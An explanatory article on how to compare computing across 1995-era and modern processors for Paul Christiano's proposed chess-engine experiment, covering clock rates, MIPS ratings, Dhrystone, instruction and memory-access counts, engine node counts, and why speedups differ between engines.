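# Comparing Computing Work Across Processors of Different Eras in Chess Engine Benchmarks

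## What is the experiment, and why does it need a unit of computing?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. Engines have become far stronger since the 1990s, as programmers wrote better ones and computers became much faster. To work out how much each contributed, we have to measure the computing done by a 1995 home computer and a present-day one in the same unit. There is no ready-made unit for this. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment that needs one, and he hoped a rough substitute would be accurate to within about a factor of two.

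### How an engine spends its time

The FAQ for Stockfish, a free and open-source engine, describes the basic method. The engine tries each of its own moves, then each of the opponent's replies, and gives every resulting position a number, called the evaluation, that estimates who stands better. It picks the move that leads to the best evaluation if the opponent also plays as well as possible. It then repeats the search one half-move deeper, and so on until it has to move. The number of possible positions grows quickly, since White has 20 moves in the starting position and usually many more later. An engine that looked at every move could search only eight or perhaps ten half-moves deep, even at millions of positions a second. Modern engines therefore drop most branches early and follow a few much further. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average.

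A node is one position that an engine visits during this search. Programs usually display their speed in nodes per second. ChessBase, which publishes the engine Fritz, shows one running at 3,232,000 in *What engines calculate*. The speed depends on both the engine and the machine. The same version of Stockfish searches more nodes per second on a faster machine and then plays better, as the Stockfish documentation notes. Nodes per second is much less reliable for comparing different engines because programmers count nodes in different ways, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second*.

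The number of nodes an engine searches also depends on the time control, which is the total thinking time each player gets for a game, often with an increment. World Chess' *Chess Time Controls* defines an increment as seconds added after every move. Engine testers write "60+0.6" for 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

Strength itself has a standard scale, called Elo. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its rating system as a way of converting fractional scores into rating differences and back, on an arbitrary scale. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* has the usual rule for the conversion. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

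e = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, since an engine's rating of, say, 3,400 Elo is relative to a particular pool of opponents under a particular time control.

A chess engine's strength depends on both the program and the machine. In one test in Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, Stockfish played a copy of itself that had eight times as much time (480+4.8 against 60+0.6), with each copy running on a single thread. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a difference of about 218 Elo. Running it on a computer eight times as fast, instead of giving it more time, would have had much the same effect. In another test, different versions of the program had equal time, and Stockfish 15 finished between 555 and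 661 Elo above Stockfish 7, depending on the set of opening positions used.

Eight times the time is three doublings, so the first test gives roughly 73 Elo per doubling. Because gains of this kind come from multiplying the computing, adding a fixed amount helps less and less as the total grows. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found the same pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction and the other fields it studied, where linear improvements in performance needed exponential increases in computing power. Chess experiments therefore report computing as ratios ("a hundred times less"), and an error in the unit is best stated as a factor too.

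Computer chess tournaments test program and machine together. The 1995 world championship in Hong Kong aimed to find "the best combination of computers and software programs", according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Computer Chess Championship Held in Hong Kong for the First Time* (1995). Quah Seng Sun's newspaper column *When computers play chess* (1995) lists the hardware used by the 24 entrants. Fourteen used personal computers with a 90 MHz Intel Pentium processor. Star Socrates had an Intel Paragon supercomputer with 1,824 processing units, and IBM's Deep Blue prototype had a workstation with 14 extra processors. Fritz, running on one of the Pentiums, beat Deep Blue in the last round. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* shows that Fritz also won the play-off against Star Socrates. Fritz was evidently a very good program for its machine, but the result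 does not show how well it would have played on the Paragon, or how well Star Socrates would have played on a Pentium.

### Two matches, on old and new hardware

Christiano proposed the experiment in July 2021 in a forum post titled *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a clean and convincing version. To help forecast AI progress, he wanted to know how easy it is to improve algorithms and software, because future AI systems may do much of that work themselves. He wrote that chess is not the most relevant field for this, but that it has an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance. One commenter objected that chess is far from typical of AI research because it advanced by slowly accumulating narrow tricks. Christiano answered that machine learning advances that way too, and that facts about several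 domains are a better basis for guessing about a new one than no facts.

His way of grading an engine is to fix a level of play and ask how much computing the engine needs to reach it. The trouble is that the answer depends on the level. Programmers in 1995 tuned their engines for the machines of 1995, and programmers today tune theirs for machines that are vastly faster and play at a level nobody was then aiming at. So Christiano splits the progress into three factors:

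1. better software
2. bigger computers
3. software that is better adapted to new, bigger computers

The hash table, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already examined, is an example of what Christiano means by adaptation. A modern engine may use a very large hash table, which helps on a modern computer but not on a 1995 machine without enough memory to hold it. Christiano thought that public information was enough to separate the first two factors, but that the third was hard to evaluate.

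Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the old-hardware match, the old engine plays on the kind of computer it was written for, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing to find the least it needs to win. In the new-hardware match, the new engine plays on its own kind of computer, and the experimenter raises the old engine's computing until the old engine wins. Each match yields a ratio of what Christiano called "ops needed" (operations needed). In his made-up example, the new engine wins with only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete.

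In this invented example, winning with 1% of the computing is a hundredfold reduction, which measures how much the software improved at the job the old engine was built for. The factor of 10,000 combines that improvement with the adaptation to bigger machines. Dividing 10,000 by 100 leaves a factor of 100 for adaptation alone. Christiano cautioned that the old-hardware match understates the pace of software progress to the extent that people stopped working on chess for small computers. He expected the usual measures of software progress to fall between the two ratios.

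Tests of Stockfish show that the ratio between two programs can change with the amount of computing. The engine's developers matched version 17 against version 14 and tested how much more time the older version needed to draw level. In very fast games (10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move), it needed about six times as much time as version 17. When the same programs played games six times as long, it needed about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, because version 17 was still ahead at the largest handicap they tried, eight times as much time.

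As the old engine, Christiano suggested the Fritz that won the 1995 championship, with the hardware and time control used there. As the new engine, he suggested the Stockfish that won Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online contest. This was a development version from January 2021, and it beat the engine Leela Chess Zero 53–47, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 20*. Its machine was far more powerful than Fritz's. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* reports that Stockfish ran on four Intel Xeon processors with a total of 88 cores (independent processing units on a chip) and 128 GiB of memory, with 120 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move.

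The pairing leaves some details unsettled, and Christiano noticed several of them himself. He allowed a different modern engine in each match, and on the old hardware he wanted whichever one plays best on "teensy computers". He asked for the old machine's memory to be matched as well as its speed. He preferred to leave out opening books and endgame tables, the stored knowledge that engines use at the start and end of a game, if producing them took more computing than the old engine's makers had available. In the comments he said that he had pictured a Stockfish from before NNUE, the small neural network that many engines now use to evaluate positions. But Stockfish had already adopted NNUE by Season 19, so the Season 20 winner is not the kind of engine he had pictured. Another commenter pointed out that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had, and recommended the older Stockfish 11.

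Running time is also a problem. If the old engine needed 10,000 times the Season 20 allowance, its 120 minutes would become 20,000 hours, or more than two years of computing for a single game. Christiano expected something like this and was willing to accept rough bounds from a few games.

### Where the unit comes in

If someone had both computers and could run both engines on each, neither match would need a unit of computing. "1% of the old hardware" would mean 1% of the thinking time on the same Pentium, which a stopwatch could measure. The ratio of 10,000 would likewise be a ratio of two thinking times on one modern machine.

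But the second of Christiano's factors, bigger computers, requires a comparison between machines, which timing one of them cannot provide. Hardly anyone wants to play the old-hardware match on old hardware, because Stockfish developers say that accurate Elo differences between top engines typically take tens of thousands of games, which is impractical on a Pentium. Experimenters would rather use a modern computer and shorten the thinking time until the engine does about as much work as it would have done in 1995. The forum contributor hippke, who ran several such experiments, told Christiano that there was no need to boot up the old machines, because plenty of trustworthy old benchmark results were still available. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* he put Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 Elo with 1997 levels of computing, which he described as "equivalent to a Pentium-II 300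 MHz". That estimate depends on how the equivalence is measured.

Christiano's paragraph on what counts as an "operation" does not define one. The number of instructions needed for the same work varies with the processor and with the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions. This makes the instruction, one elementary command of a processor, such as adding two numbers, a poor unit, although it is the obvious candidate. Christiano expected comparisons between new and old computers to be awkward. He thought they would be easier among consumer microprocessors, the main chips of ordinary personal computers, and hoped for "only a little bit of uncertainty (e.g. a factor of 2)", but gave no measurement to support that figure. His default for the new hardware, however, is an 88-core server, which is not a consumer machine. He added that the run on old hardware should probably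 use just one processor.

He proposed playing the games first and clarifying the hardware question afterwards by seeing how fast the computers run "simple relevant backgrounds". He evidently meant benchmarks, which are fixed programs that people time on different machines to compare them. This order is sound, provided the experimenter plays at many time settings. The games then give a curve of strength against thinking time on one known computer, and the experimenter uses benchmarks to find the point on the curve that corresponds to 1995 hardware. If a better benchmark appears later, the experimenter can move the point without replaying the games.

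### The speed ratio

What the benchmarks deliver is a speed ratio. Take a fixed piece of work W, the calibration workload, and time it on both processors:

speed ratio for W = (time for W on the old processor) / (time for W on the new processor).

Suppose a program takes 600 seconds on a 1995 computer and 2 seconds on a new one, a speed ratio of 300. If an engine had 180 seconds for a move on the old machine, the equivalent on the new one should be 180 / 300 = 0.6 seconds. If the ratio is uncertain by a factor of two either way, it lies between 150 and 600, and the equivalent thinking time is between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds.

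The ratio depends on W. A different program might take 600 seconds on the old machine and 4 on the new, for a ratio of 150. Each ratio would be correct for its own program, but neither would hold for the two computers in general.

The amounts of "compute" that chess experiments report are running times multiplied by a measured speed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, for instance, hippke uses a rating list whose games ran on an Intel i7-4770K processor at 9.2 million nodes per second. Multiplying that speed by the average of 4 seconds per move gives 36.8 million nodes per move. The 4 seconds are the same for every engine on the list, but the speed depends on which engine was searching. When Stockfish evaluates positions with NNUE, it typically searches about half as many nodes per second on the same processor, according to Stockfish documentation, yet it plays much better.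 A node count would show half as much computing for the same running time. To compare amounts of computing between 1995 and the present, someone must first decide which engine's speed to measure, and on what work.

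## Can clock cycles, instructions or searched positions serve as the operation?

A processor's clock cycles and executed instructions are easy to count, and a chess engine displays the number of positions, or nodes, it has searched. To serve as Christiano's "operation", a unit must give about the same count for the same chess calculation on a 1995 computer and on a new one. Cycles and instructions both fail this test, and instruction counts for the same calculation can differ even on one computer. Nodes do not measure computing either, but they can be used to compare two machines as long as both run the same engine.

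### Clock cycles

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps the parts of a processor in step, and the clock rate is the number of ticks per second. The Pentiums at the 1995 championship ran at 90 MHz, or 90 million cycles a second. The Intel Core i9-14900K, a desktop processor from 2023, can run at 5.7 GHz. If both did the same amount of work in a cycle, the i9 would be 63 times as fast, but designers have spent decades getting processors to do more in each cycle.

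Early processors did very little in each clock cycle. In *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* (1984), Emer and Clark used a counting board to record how a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer spent its cycles while real and simulated users edited text, wrote programs and queried databases. The machine ran at five million cycles a second, and the average instruction took 10.6 cycles, of which about 7.3 went on computation, 1.2 on reading and writing memory, and 2.1 on waiting.

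On the i9, by contrast, Stockfish completes roughly two to four instructions per cycle. Such gains can come from any of the three parts into which *Understanding some simple processor-performance limits* (Emma, 1997) divides the cycles per instruction: the work inherent in the instruction, pipeline delays and memory delays. The VAX carried out an instruction as a series of small steps, so the inherent work alone took several cycles, while later processors do most instructions in a single step. A pipelined processor starts the next instruction before it has finished the last, and it loses cycles when an instruction needs a result that is not ready or when it guesses wrongly which way the program will go at a branch. Modern chips reduce memory delays with large caches, which keep recently used data close to the processor. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*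 suggests better guessing, larger caches and faster memory as reasons why computers kept improving after clock rates levelled off in the mid-2000s.

Many processors can also start several instructions in the same cycle. Slater (1992), the editor of *Microprocessor Report*, gave the example of the SuperSPARC, which ran at 40 MHz and could start three at once, for a peak of 120 million instructions a second. He warned readers not to expect three times the speed of a processor that starts one at a time, because one instruction often has to wait for another's result.

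A processor with a lower clock rate can therefore be faster. The computer maker MIPS (1987) reported that its M/500, with an 8 MHz processor, ran the small, popular benchmark Dhrystone twice as fast as a Sun-3/260 with a 25 MHz processor. The M/500 thus did more than six times as much work per cycle. On a set of scientific calculations, the two machines were about equally fast, which means the M/500 did only about three times as much work per cycle. So even for a single pair of machines, no fixed correction can convert cycles into work.

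Over longer periods the discrepancy is much larger. In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, Henning (2021) ran a 1989 benchmark suite on one core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6354 and estimated that the core was 17,826 times as fast as the VAX-11/780. The Xeon's nominal clock rate of 3 GHz is 600 times the VAX's, so the core did about 30 times as much work per cycle, or somewhat less if it ran above that rate. Some of this increase is due to the modern compiler Henning used.

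Within a single processor design, clock rate is a good guide to performance. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* reports that performance on an i9-14900K rises in proportion to clock rate between 5.7 and 6.0 GHz, though this is a narrow range. Between different chips, the relationship is much weaker. Shape of Code fitted a formula to 9,161 results from a 2017 benchmark suite and found that varying the clock rate from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz accounted for a difference of only about 22%, while the range of memory speeds accounted for a factor of two. Nearly all the results came from server processors, so the exact numbers may not hold for home computers.

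### What a MIPS figure measures

Most old computers have a published speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Multiplying this figure by the thinking time usually doesn't give the number of instructions per move, because the people who published the figures had not counted any instructions.

Slater recounts that manufacturers first used actual instruction counts, which he calls "native MIPS". These counts depend on the program, and they are of little use for comparing processors with different instruction sets, the commands each processor understands. Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, "All instructions, however, are not equal." A processor with simple instructions needs more of them to do the same work than one with complex instructions.

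The VAX had both simple and complex instructions. Emer and Clark found that a simple instruction, such as a move or an addition, needed little more than one cycle for the execution itself. The average character instruction, which handled a string of about 40 characters, needed 117. A processor without such an instruction would have to loop through the string, executing dozens of simple instructions, so its MIPS figure would be much higher for the same job.

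Manufacturers then turned to comparisons with the VAX-11/780. A computer rated at "10 VAX MIPS" was ten times as fast as a VAX, however many instructions it executed. According to *Millions of instructions per second*, the VAX counted as 1 MIPS because Digital had marketed it as equal to an IBM System/370 executing a million instructions a second. The VAX itself executed only about 470,000 a second, because it ran at five million cycles a second and averaged 10.6 cycles per instruction. A VAX MIPS rating is therefore a speed relative to the VAX, and like any speed ratio it depends on the program.

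For many years that program was Dhrystone, which Reinhold Weicker wrote in 1984 as an imitation of typical software. It runs a short loop over and over and reports how many times per second it completed the loop. To convert the result to MIPS, people divide by the VAX's score:

Dhrystone MIPS = (Dhrystones per second) / 1,757.

The reference value of 1,757 itself depends on software. It comes from a VAX running Digital's own operating system, with an optimizing compiler. The company MIPS tested the same model with a version of Unix and got 1,571, about 11% less. *Meaningful Indicators of System Performance* reports just under 1,800 or just under 1,900 with the GNU compiler, depending on the version of Dhrystone.

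Compiler settings made a larger difference on newer machines. The fastest computer that the company MIPS tested, its own M/1000, completed between 15,100 and 25,000 Dhrystones a second, depending on how much the compiler optimized the program. Those scores correspond to 8.6 and 14.2 MIPS. The higher score relied on a technique that the benchmark's rules prohibited, but the best permitted score was still 13.5 MIPS. The company preferred to rate the machine at 10 MIPS, based on larger programs such as its compiler and its chip-design software.

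The computer maker MIPS was unusually open about how imprecise mips ratings were. It wrote that a "5-mips" machine could be anywhere from four to six times as fast as a VAX, and cited a characterization of Digital's VAX 8700, a "6 mips" machine, as between three and seven times as fast. On four ordinary Unix programs, the M/1000 ranged from 8.6 times as fast as the VAX for a text-search program to 13.7 times as fast for one that compares files.

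Dhrystone has several peculiarities that explain why it misleads:

- It can spend 30–40% of its time copying strings of 30 characters, MIPS found, while strings in real programs are usually much shorter.
- It calls functions unusually often, which was slow on a VAX. Most other machines therefore looked better by comparison.
- It is tiny. Texas Instruments' *Dhrystone* notes that its behaviour changes radically once a processor's cache is big enough to hold the main loop. From then on the benchmark hardly tests memory at all.

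Compilers can also easily invalidate small benchmarks. If a program never uses a result it calculates, an optimizing compiler leaves the calculation out. Henning describes a manufacturer's 1985 report of 50 small benchmarks, two of which ran in zero seconds for this reason. Weicker released a second version of Dhrystone that was harder to shortcut, but Slater complained in 1992 that major companies still quoted version 1.1 because it gave higher scores. Weicker's warning that relying on the old version's figures "can be hazardous to your professional health" is repeated in *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results*, a public table of scores (Aburto, 1993).

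A chess engine has little in common with Dhrystone, a loop that copies strings and fits in the smallest cache. The engine looks up positions at random places in a large hash table and takes many branches that are hard to predict. Dividing its speed by a MIPS figure to get "nodes per MIPS" gives a result that depends on how well the compiler of the day handled Dhrystone. Counting the instructions executed in a chess search would at least avoid this problem, and modern processors have built-in counters for it.

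### Six positions and five instruction counts

SPEC CPU 2026, a recent suite of benchmark programs, includes a version of Stockfish that can evaluate positions with either NNUE, the small neural network, or the older "classical" method, a set of rules written by programmers. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)*, Stockfish searched the same six positions to a depth of 26 with each method, on one core of the i9-14900K at 5.7 GHz. The source code stayed the same, but the compiler and its settings changed, which changed the instructions in the finished program.

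| Evaluation | Compiler and permitted instructions | Instructions (billions) | Memory reads and writes (billions) | Time (seconds) | Instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | GCC 14, basic set | 532 | 195 | 47 | 2.0 |
| Classical | GCC 14, basic set plus bit counting | 454 | 177 | 44 | 1.8 |
| Neural network | GCC 14, basic set | 1,342 | 244 | 77 | 3.1 |
| Neural network | GCC 15, basic set | 1,015 | 233 | 49 | 3.6 |
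| Neural network | GCC 14, everything the i9 supports | 447 | 164 | 32 | 2.4 |

The last column follows from the others. For example, 47 seconds at 5.7 GHz is 268 billion cycles, so 532 billion instructions in that time is about two per cycle.

The "basic set" consists of the instructions that every 64-bit PC processor has. Compilers use only these by default so that the program will run on any of those processors. With the neural network, allowing other instructions as well cut the number executed to a third, from 1,342 billion to 447 billion, though the engine still searched the same positions and did the same arithmetic.

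The reason is a small loop in which the network evaluates a position by multiplying long lists of small whole numbers in pairs and adding up the products. The i9 has a vector instruction that multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to running totals. The basic instruction set has no equivalent, so the program must convert the numbers to a larger format before multiplying and adding them. The basic version needs 28 instructions to handle 16 pairs, while the version with the vector instruction handles 32 pairs in five, including those that control the loop.

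A new compiler can also do the same work with fewer instructions from the same instruction set. GCC 15 converted the numbers more efficiently than GCC 14, which saved about a quarter of the instructions and more than a third of the time. *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole suite, reports up to a threefold reduction in instructions compared with GCC 13.

Classical evaluation had less to gain because it does not use the network, but one instruction still made a difference. An engine often has to count the ones in a bitboard, a 64-bit number with one bit for each square, for example to find how many squares a piece attacks. Most processors since about 2008 can do this with one instruction. When the compiler was not allowed to use that instruction, each count took a 21-instruction routine, plus a few instructions to call it and return. Allowing it removed 78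 billion instructions, 15% of the total, and cut running time by 6%.

Neither saving in instructions matched the saving in time. The neural-network version with the full set executed a third as many instructions as the basic one but took 42% of the time. Each of its instructions did more work, and the processor completed fewer of them per cycle. Measured in native MIPS, the i9 would therefore appear to be a faster computer when running the slow version, at 17.4 billion instructions a second, than when running the fast one, at 14.0 billion.

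Instruction counts also vary between processors. Li and colleagues compiled the suite's integer programs with the same compiler settings for nine server machines from Intel, AMD, Ampere and Nvidia, and found instruction counts from 0.72 to 1.51 times the norm. An Othello engine, which works much like a chess engine, needed 20–30% fewer instructions with the Arm instruction set than with the Intel one. Instructions per cycle varied even more. On a single Intel server chip, they ranged from about 0.55 for a compiler to 4.96 for an encryption program, so a billion instructions could take nine times as long in the compiler as in the encryption program.

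Instructions remain a poor unit even if the exact executable file is fixed and not only the source code, although the count would then hardly vary. A file that uses the i9's special instruction will not run on a 1995 Pentium, and neither will the basic version, because the Pentium is a 32-bit processor. Restricting both machines to the instructions they share would be unfair to the newer one. On the i9, giving up everything beyond the basic set makes the neural-network engine 2.4 times slower, which is already more than the factor of two that Christiano hoped for as the total uncertainty. The classical engine loses only about 10% of its speed. If one fixed program did run on both machines, timing it would give the speed ratio directly, without counting instructions.

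### Counting memory accesses

The computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed a unit that does not depend on the instruction set, the "mem", which is one read from or write to memory. *An Empirical Study* (2025) uses mems to measure a program's performance because the count does not change with the processor or the system around it. The count does not include calculations on numbers that the processor already holds, which is a sensible simplification for a program that mostly follows links from one piece of data to another.

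The Stockfish measurements allow a rough test of counting memory accesses, as Knuth does. The i9's counters record every read and write. This differs slightly from Knuth's count because a single vector instruction can fetch 32 bytes at once and compilers add some accesses. Still, memory accesses varied less than instructions, falling by a factor of 1.5 between the slowest and fastest neural-network versions while instructions fell by a factor of 3.0.

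The running time, however, fell by 2.4. The special instruction mostly saved arithmetic, which mems don't count. This omission could be just as serious on older machines. In Emer and Clark's measurements, the VAX spent about two thirds of its cycles on computation and only a tenth on the reads and writes themselves.

Counting mems also assumes that every memory access takes the same time. Johnson, in an article on how programmers estimate running times, calls this a uniform memory model. He points out that specialists in numerical work similarly used to count arithmetic operations, but stopped when they found that the counts had very little to do with running times.

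On the VAX, treating all memory reads as taking equal time was a tolerable approximation. A read took one cycle if the data was in the cache and about six more if it wasn't. RAMCloud's *Main Memory Latency* lists measurements for three processors from about 2008, on which a single access to main memory took between 174 and 329 cycles. A read from the nearest cache takes only a few. An access took 65 nanoseconds on the list's Intel Core i7-920, compared with a 1,200-nanosecond wait on the VAX. Memory had therefore become 18 times faster, but the clock rate had risen more than 500-fold.

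Chess engines make these slow accesses constantly. In the classical test, Stockfish spent 18% of its time looking up positions in the hash table, mostly because it had to wait for data from unpredictable places in memory. Each lookup counts as only a few mems, but the time it takes depends on the sizes of the table and cache, and on whether the engine has recently looked at the same entry. Because mem counts leave out these factors, they are useful for comparing two algorithms in theory but not for predicting how much faster a search will run on a different computer.

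### Nodes

Nodes have the advantage of being specific to chess, unlike the other units, and an engine can count them without special counters in the processor. But the programmer decides what counts as a node. One engine may count each move it makes on its internal board, while another counts each position it begins to search. They may also differ on whether to count positions found in the hash table that need no further search. Most engines extend the search at the end of each line, following captures until the position is quiet, and a programmer could include or exclude these extra positions.

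If a search visits one million positions in its main part and three million in the extensions, an engine that counts every position reports four million nodes, and one that counts only the main part reports one million. The first appears four times as fast, although both did the same work in the same time.

Counting nodes the same way in every program would not solve the problem, because the work per node can vary greatly, even within one program. In the Stockfish tests, evaluating positions took about 27% of the running time with classical evaluation, including the routine for counting bits. With the neural network, it took 81% in the basic version and 54% in the version that used all the i9's instructions. The rest of the time went on generating moves, looking up the hash table and managing the search. That took about 15 seconds in both neural-network versions, as one would expect if they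 searched the same positions.

We can use these shares to estimate the relative time per node. If everything apart from evaluation takes the same time per node with either method, a node with the neural network took almost four times as long as a classical one in the basic version, and less than twice as long in the version with the full set. Under the same assumption, the engine with the network needed fewer than half as many nodes to reach the same depth. The relative time per node in Stockfish therefore depended on a compiler setting.

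Engines from different decades differ far more than this. Programmers can use computing time to evaluate positions better, choose which moves to examine, or visit more positions. Only the last of these raises nodes per second.

It is nevertheless a good way to compare two computers that run the same engine. Let N be the number of nodes that the engine counts when it searches a fixed set of positions to a fixed depth. If this takes t_old seconds on the old machine and t_new seconds on the new one, the ratio of the two node rates is

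(N / t_new) / (N / t_old) = t_old / t_new.

N cancels, leaving the speed ratio for this engine. The ratio doesn't depend on what the programmer chose to count or how much work a node involves, as long as both are the same on the two machines.

To make sure that both machines do the same search, the experimenter should use the same engine version, the same hash table size and a single core, and should stop the search at a fixed depth. If the node totals differ, the machines have not done the same search. With a fixed time, the faster machine would get further and fill more of its hash table, so the ratio would be only approximate. The experimenter should also say how the compiler built the program for each machine. The two extreme neural-network versions of Stockfish differ in node rate by a factor of 2.4 on the same chip.

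With two different engines, N no longer cancels. In a made-up example, an old engine searches 100,000 nodes a second on an old computer, and a new engine searches 2 million on a new one. The ratio of 20 combines the difference between the computers with the difference between the engines' nodes. Running the old engine on the new computer as well separates the two. If it searches 30 million nodes a second there, the new computer is 300 times as fast for that engine, and one of the new engine's nodes takes as long as 15 of the old engine's.

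This exchange rate could turn nodes into a common unit only if it were the same on both computers, which would require both engines to gain the same factor from the new hardware. The rate would differ if, for example, the new engine managed only 4,000 nodes a second on the old computer. One of its nodes would then take as long there as 25 of the old engine's, and the speed ratio for the new engine would be 500.

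## Why does a new processor speed up different engines by different factors?

In September 2010, two chess programmers worked out how much faster home computers had become since the mid-1990s, and their answers differed by more than a factor of two. Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, used an old commercial engine called Rebel. In the forum thread *harware vs software advances*, he reported that the same copy of Rebel ran 55 times as fast on an Intel Core 2 Duo notebook as on a 90 MHz Pentium. One core of the i7-980X, then Intel's fastest desktop processor, was another 1.95 times as fast, for a total speedup of 107, which Dailey rounded to 100. Bob Hyatt used his own engine, Crafty, and reported in *Final results* that the 1995 version searched 20,000 nodes a second on the 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core i7. Each i7 core therefore searched 5 million nodes a second, 250 times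 as many as the Pentium.

Neither figure is exact. Hyatt's old machine had a 133 MHz Pentium, and he scaled its 30,000 nodes a second down to 90 MHz. But the gap between the figures is too large to be a rounding error. A program that computes digits of pi sped up by a different factor, about 160, on a similar pair of machines, according to second-hand figures that Dailey quoted. Hyatt told Dailey that "different programs scale differently", depending on the hardware their authors optimized them for. The main causes are the length of the numbers a processor handles, its special instructions, the delay in reaching memory, and how well the code fits the chip.

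### Word length

A 32-bit processor such as the Pentium handles whole numbers of up to 32 binary digits in one step, and a 64-bit processor handles up to 64. A bitboard has one bit for each of the 64 squares, so it fits in one word on a 64-bit processor. The university course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* explain that it takes up two words on a 32-bit machine. To find which enemy pieces a rook attacks, an engine compares the bitboard of squares the rook attacks with the bitboard of enemy pieces and keeps the bits that are 1 in both. This takes one instruction on a 64-bit processor and two on a Pentium. Shifting all the bits along the bitboard is more awkward on a 32-bit processor, because bits that leave one half have to be carried into the other.

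Many older engines used a "mailbox" board, an array with one entry per square that records which piece stands there. The entries are small numbers, so longer machine words do little to speed up these engines.

64-bit PC processors also have eight more registers, the slots that hold the numbers a processor is working on. With too few registers, a program has to keep moving numbers out to memory and back. Hyatt, in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, pointed out that a program gets the extra registers only if someone recompiles it for 64 bits and runs it on a 64-bit operating system. He could do this with Crafty, but Dailey had no source code for Rebel and had to run the old file unchanged.

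How much the move to 64 bits helps depends on the engine, even among those that use bitboards. In *Speedup with bitboards on 64-bit CPUs*, Romstad reported that bitboards were 20–30% slower than his old mailbox board on his 32-bit processor, and asked other programmers for their experience. Buzz had gained a factor of 2.2 and Arasan only 10–25%, while one programmer had heard of a gain of about 60% for Rybka. Telepath, a bitboard program, ran at half the speed of the same programmer's mailbox program when both were compiled for 32 bits, but its 64-bit version was 20% faster than the mailbox program. That is a relative gain of 2.4, though some of it may come from the compiler, since a newer 32-bit compiler had already made Telepath a third faster.

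One programmer in the discussion attributed Arasan's small gain to its "rotated" bitboards. These are extra copies of the board with the squares in a different order, which the engine uses to look up a piece's moves in large tables. This method avoids 64-bit arithmetic, which helps on a 32-bit chip, but the program still does all the look-ups when recompiled for 64 bits.

Dailey thought that Crafty's figure of 250 exaggerated hardware progress, because a bitboard engine was at a disadvantage on the 32-bit Pentium, and he suggested dividing it by about 1.5. Hyatt answered that Crafty had been as fast as any engine he knew on 32-bit machines, and that Dailey's 1.5 had no reliable source. Even with Dailey's correction, Crafty's figure would be about 167, still well above Rebel's 107, so word length probably explains only part of the difference.

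### Special instructions

The bit-counting and vector instructions of modern processors speed up only programs that use them. The Chessprogramming wiki's *X86 64* notes that high-level languages do not by default support the instructions most useful for bitboards, so programmers have to write code that uses them explicitly. An engine from 1995 does not contain code for these modern instructions.

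In the i9 tests, newer vector instructions helped Stockfish's neural-network version far more than the classical one. The gap in speedup is probably even larger when the comparison starts from a 1995 Pentium. Even the basic 64-bit instruction set includes vector instructions that work on 128 bits at a time, but the Pentium had none and would have to do the network's multiplications one by one.

### Waiting for memory

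Memory has sped up less than processors have, so each memory access now takes more clock cycles. One forum commenter put an access at about 15 cycles on a 100 MHz Intel 486 and about 100 on a Skylake chip, Intel's design from 2015. The Skylake figure is lower than those given earlier for 2008 processors.

Waiting for memory lowers the speed ratio, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a new processor has 40 times the clock rate of an old one and needs a quarter as many cycles for the same calculation. An engine that needs 1,000 cycles per node on the old chip and never waits for memory will need 250 on the new one, so it will run 160 times as fast. Now add one access to main memory per node, which by the commenter's figures takes 15 cycles on the old chip and 100 on the new one. The node then takes 1,015 cycles on the old chip and 350 on the new one, and the ratio falls to 116. With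 three accesses per node, it falls to 76.

Real engines lose less than this, because a modern processor can do other work while it waits, and an engine can request a hash table entry before it needs it. Programmers also arrange data to suit the machine. Hyatt's example is storing four hash table entries side by side. Current processors fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so the engine can check all four entries with one access. A 486 fetches only 16 bytes at a time and might need four accesses. A new engine with this layout would have a higher speed ratio than an old one that looks at a single entry.

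The speedup also depends on the size of the engine's transposition table. A 4 MB table was large for a home computer in 1995, but it fits in the cache of a current desktop processor, where access is quick. The same engine can therefore search more nodes per second with a 4 MB table than with a 1 GB table. Experimenters should measure the speed ratio with the table size that the match will use.

### Code that fits one chip

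Intel promised in an optimization manual that programs written for its processors as far back as the 8086 would run on the Pentium II "without any modification or recompilation", but not that they would run as fast as the chip allowed. The rest of the manual explains how to tune them.

The Pentium Pro, which Intel called the P6 before its release in 1995, shows how much a speedup can depend on the software. It was well ahead of the Pentium in 32-bit benchmarks. But on 16-bit programs under Windows 3.1, a 133 MHz Pentium beat a 150 MHz P6, and even a 100 MHz Pentium matched it, according to preliminary Intel figures in *News & Views / September 1995*. *P6 Underperforms on 16-Bit Software* (1995) attributes the P6's poor results to older code that switched often between segments (the blocks into which older programs divided memory), wrote to only part of a register, and read numbers that were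 not aligned with the boundaries at which the processor fetches data.

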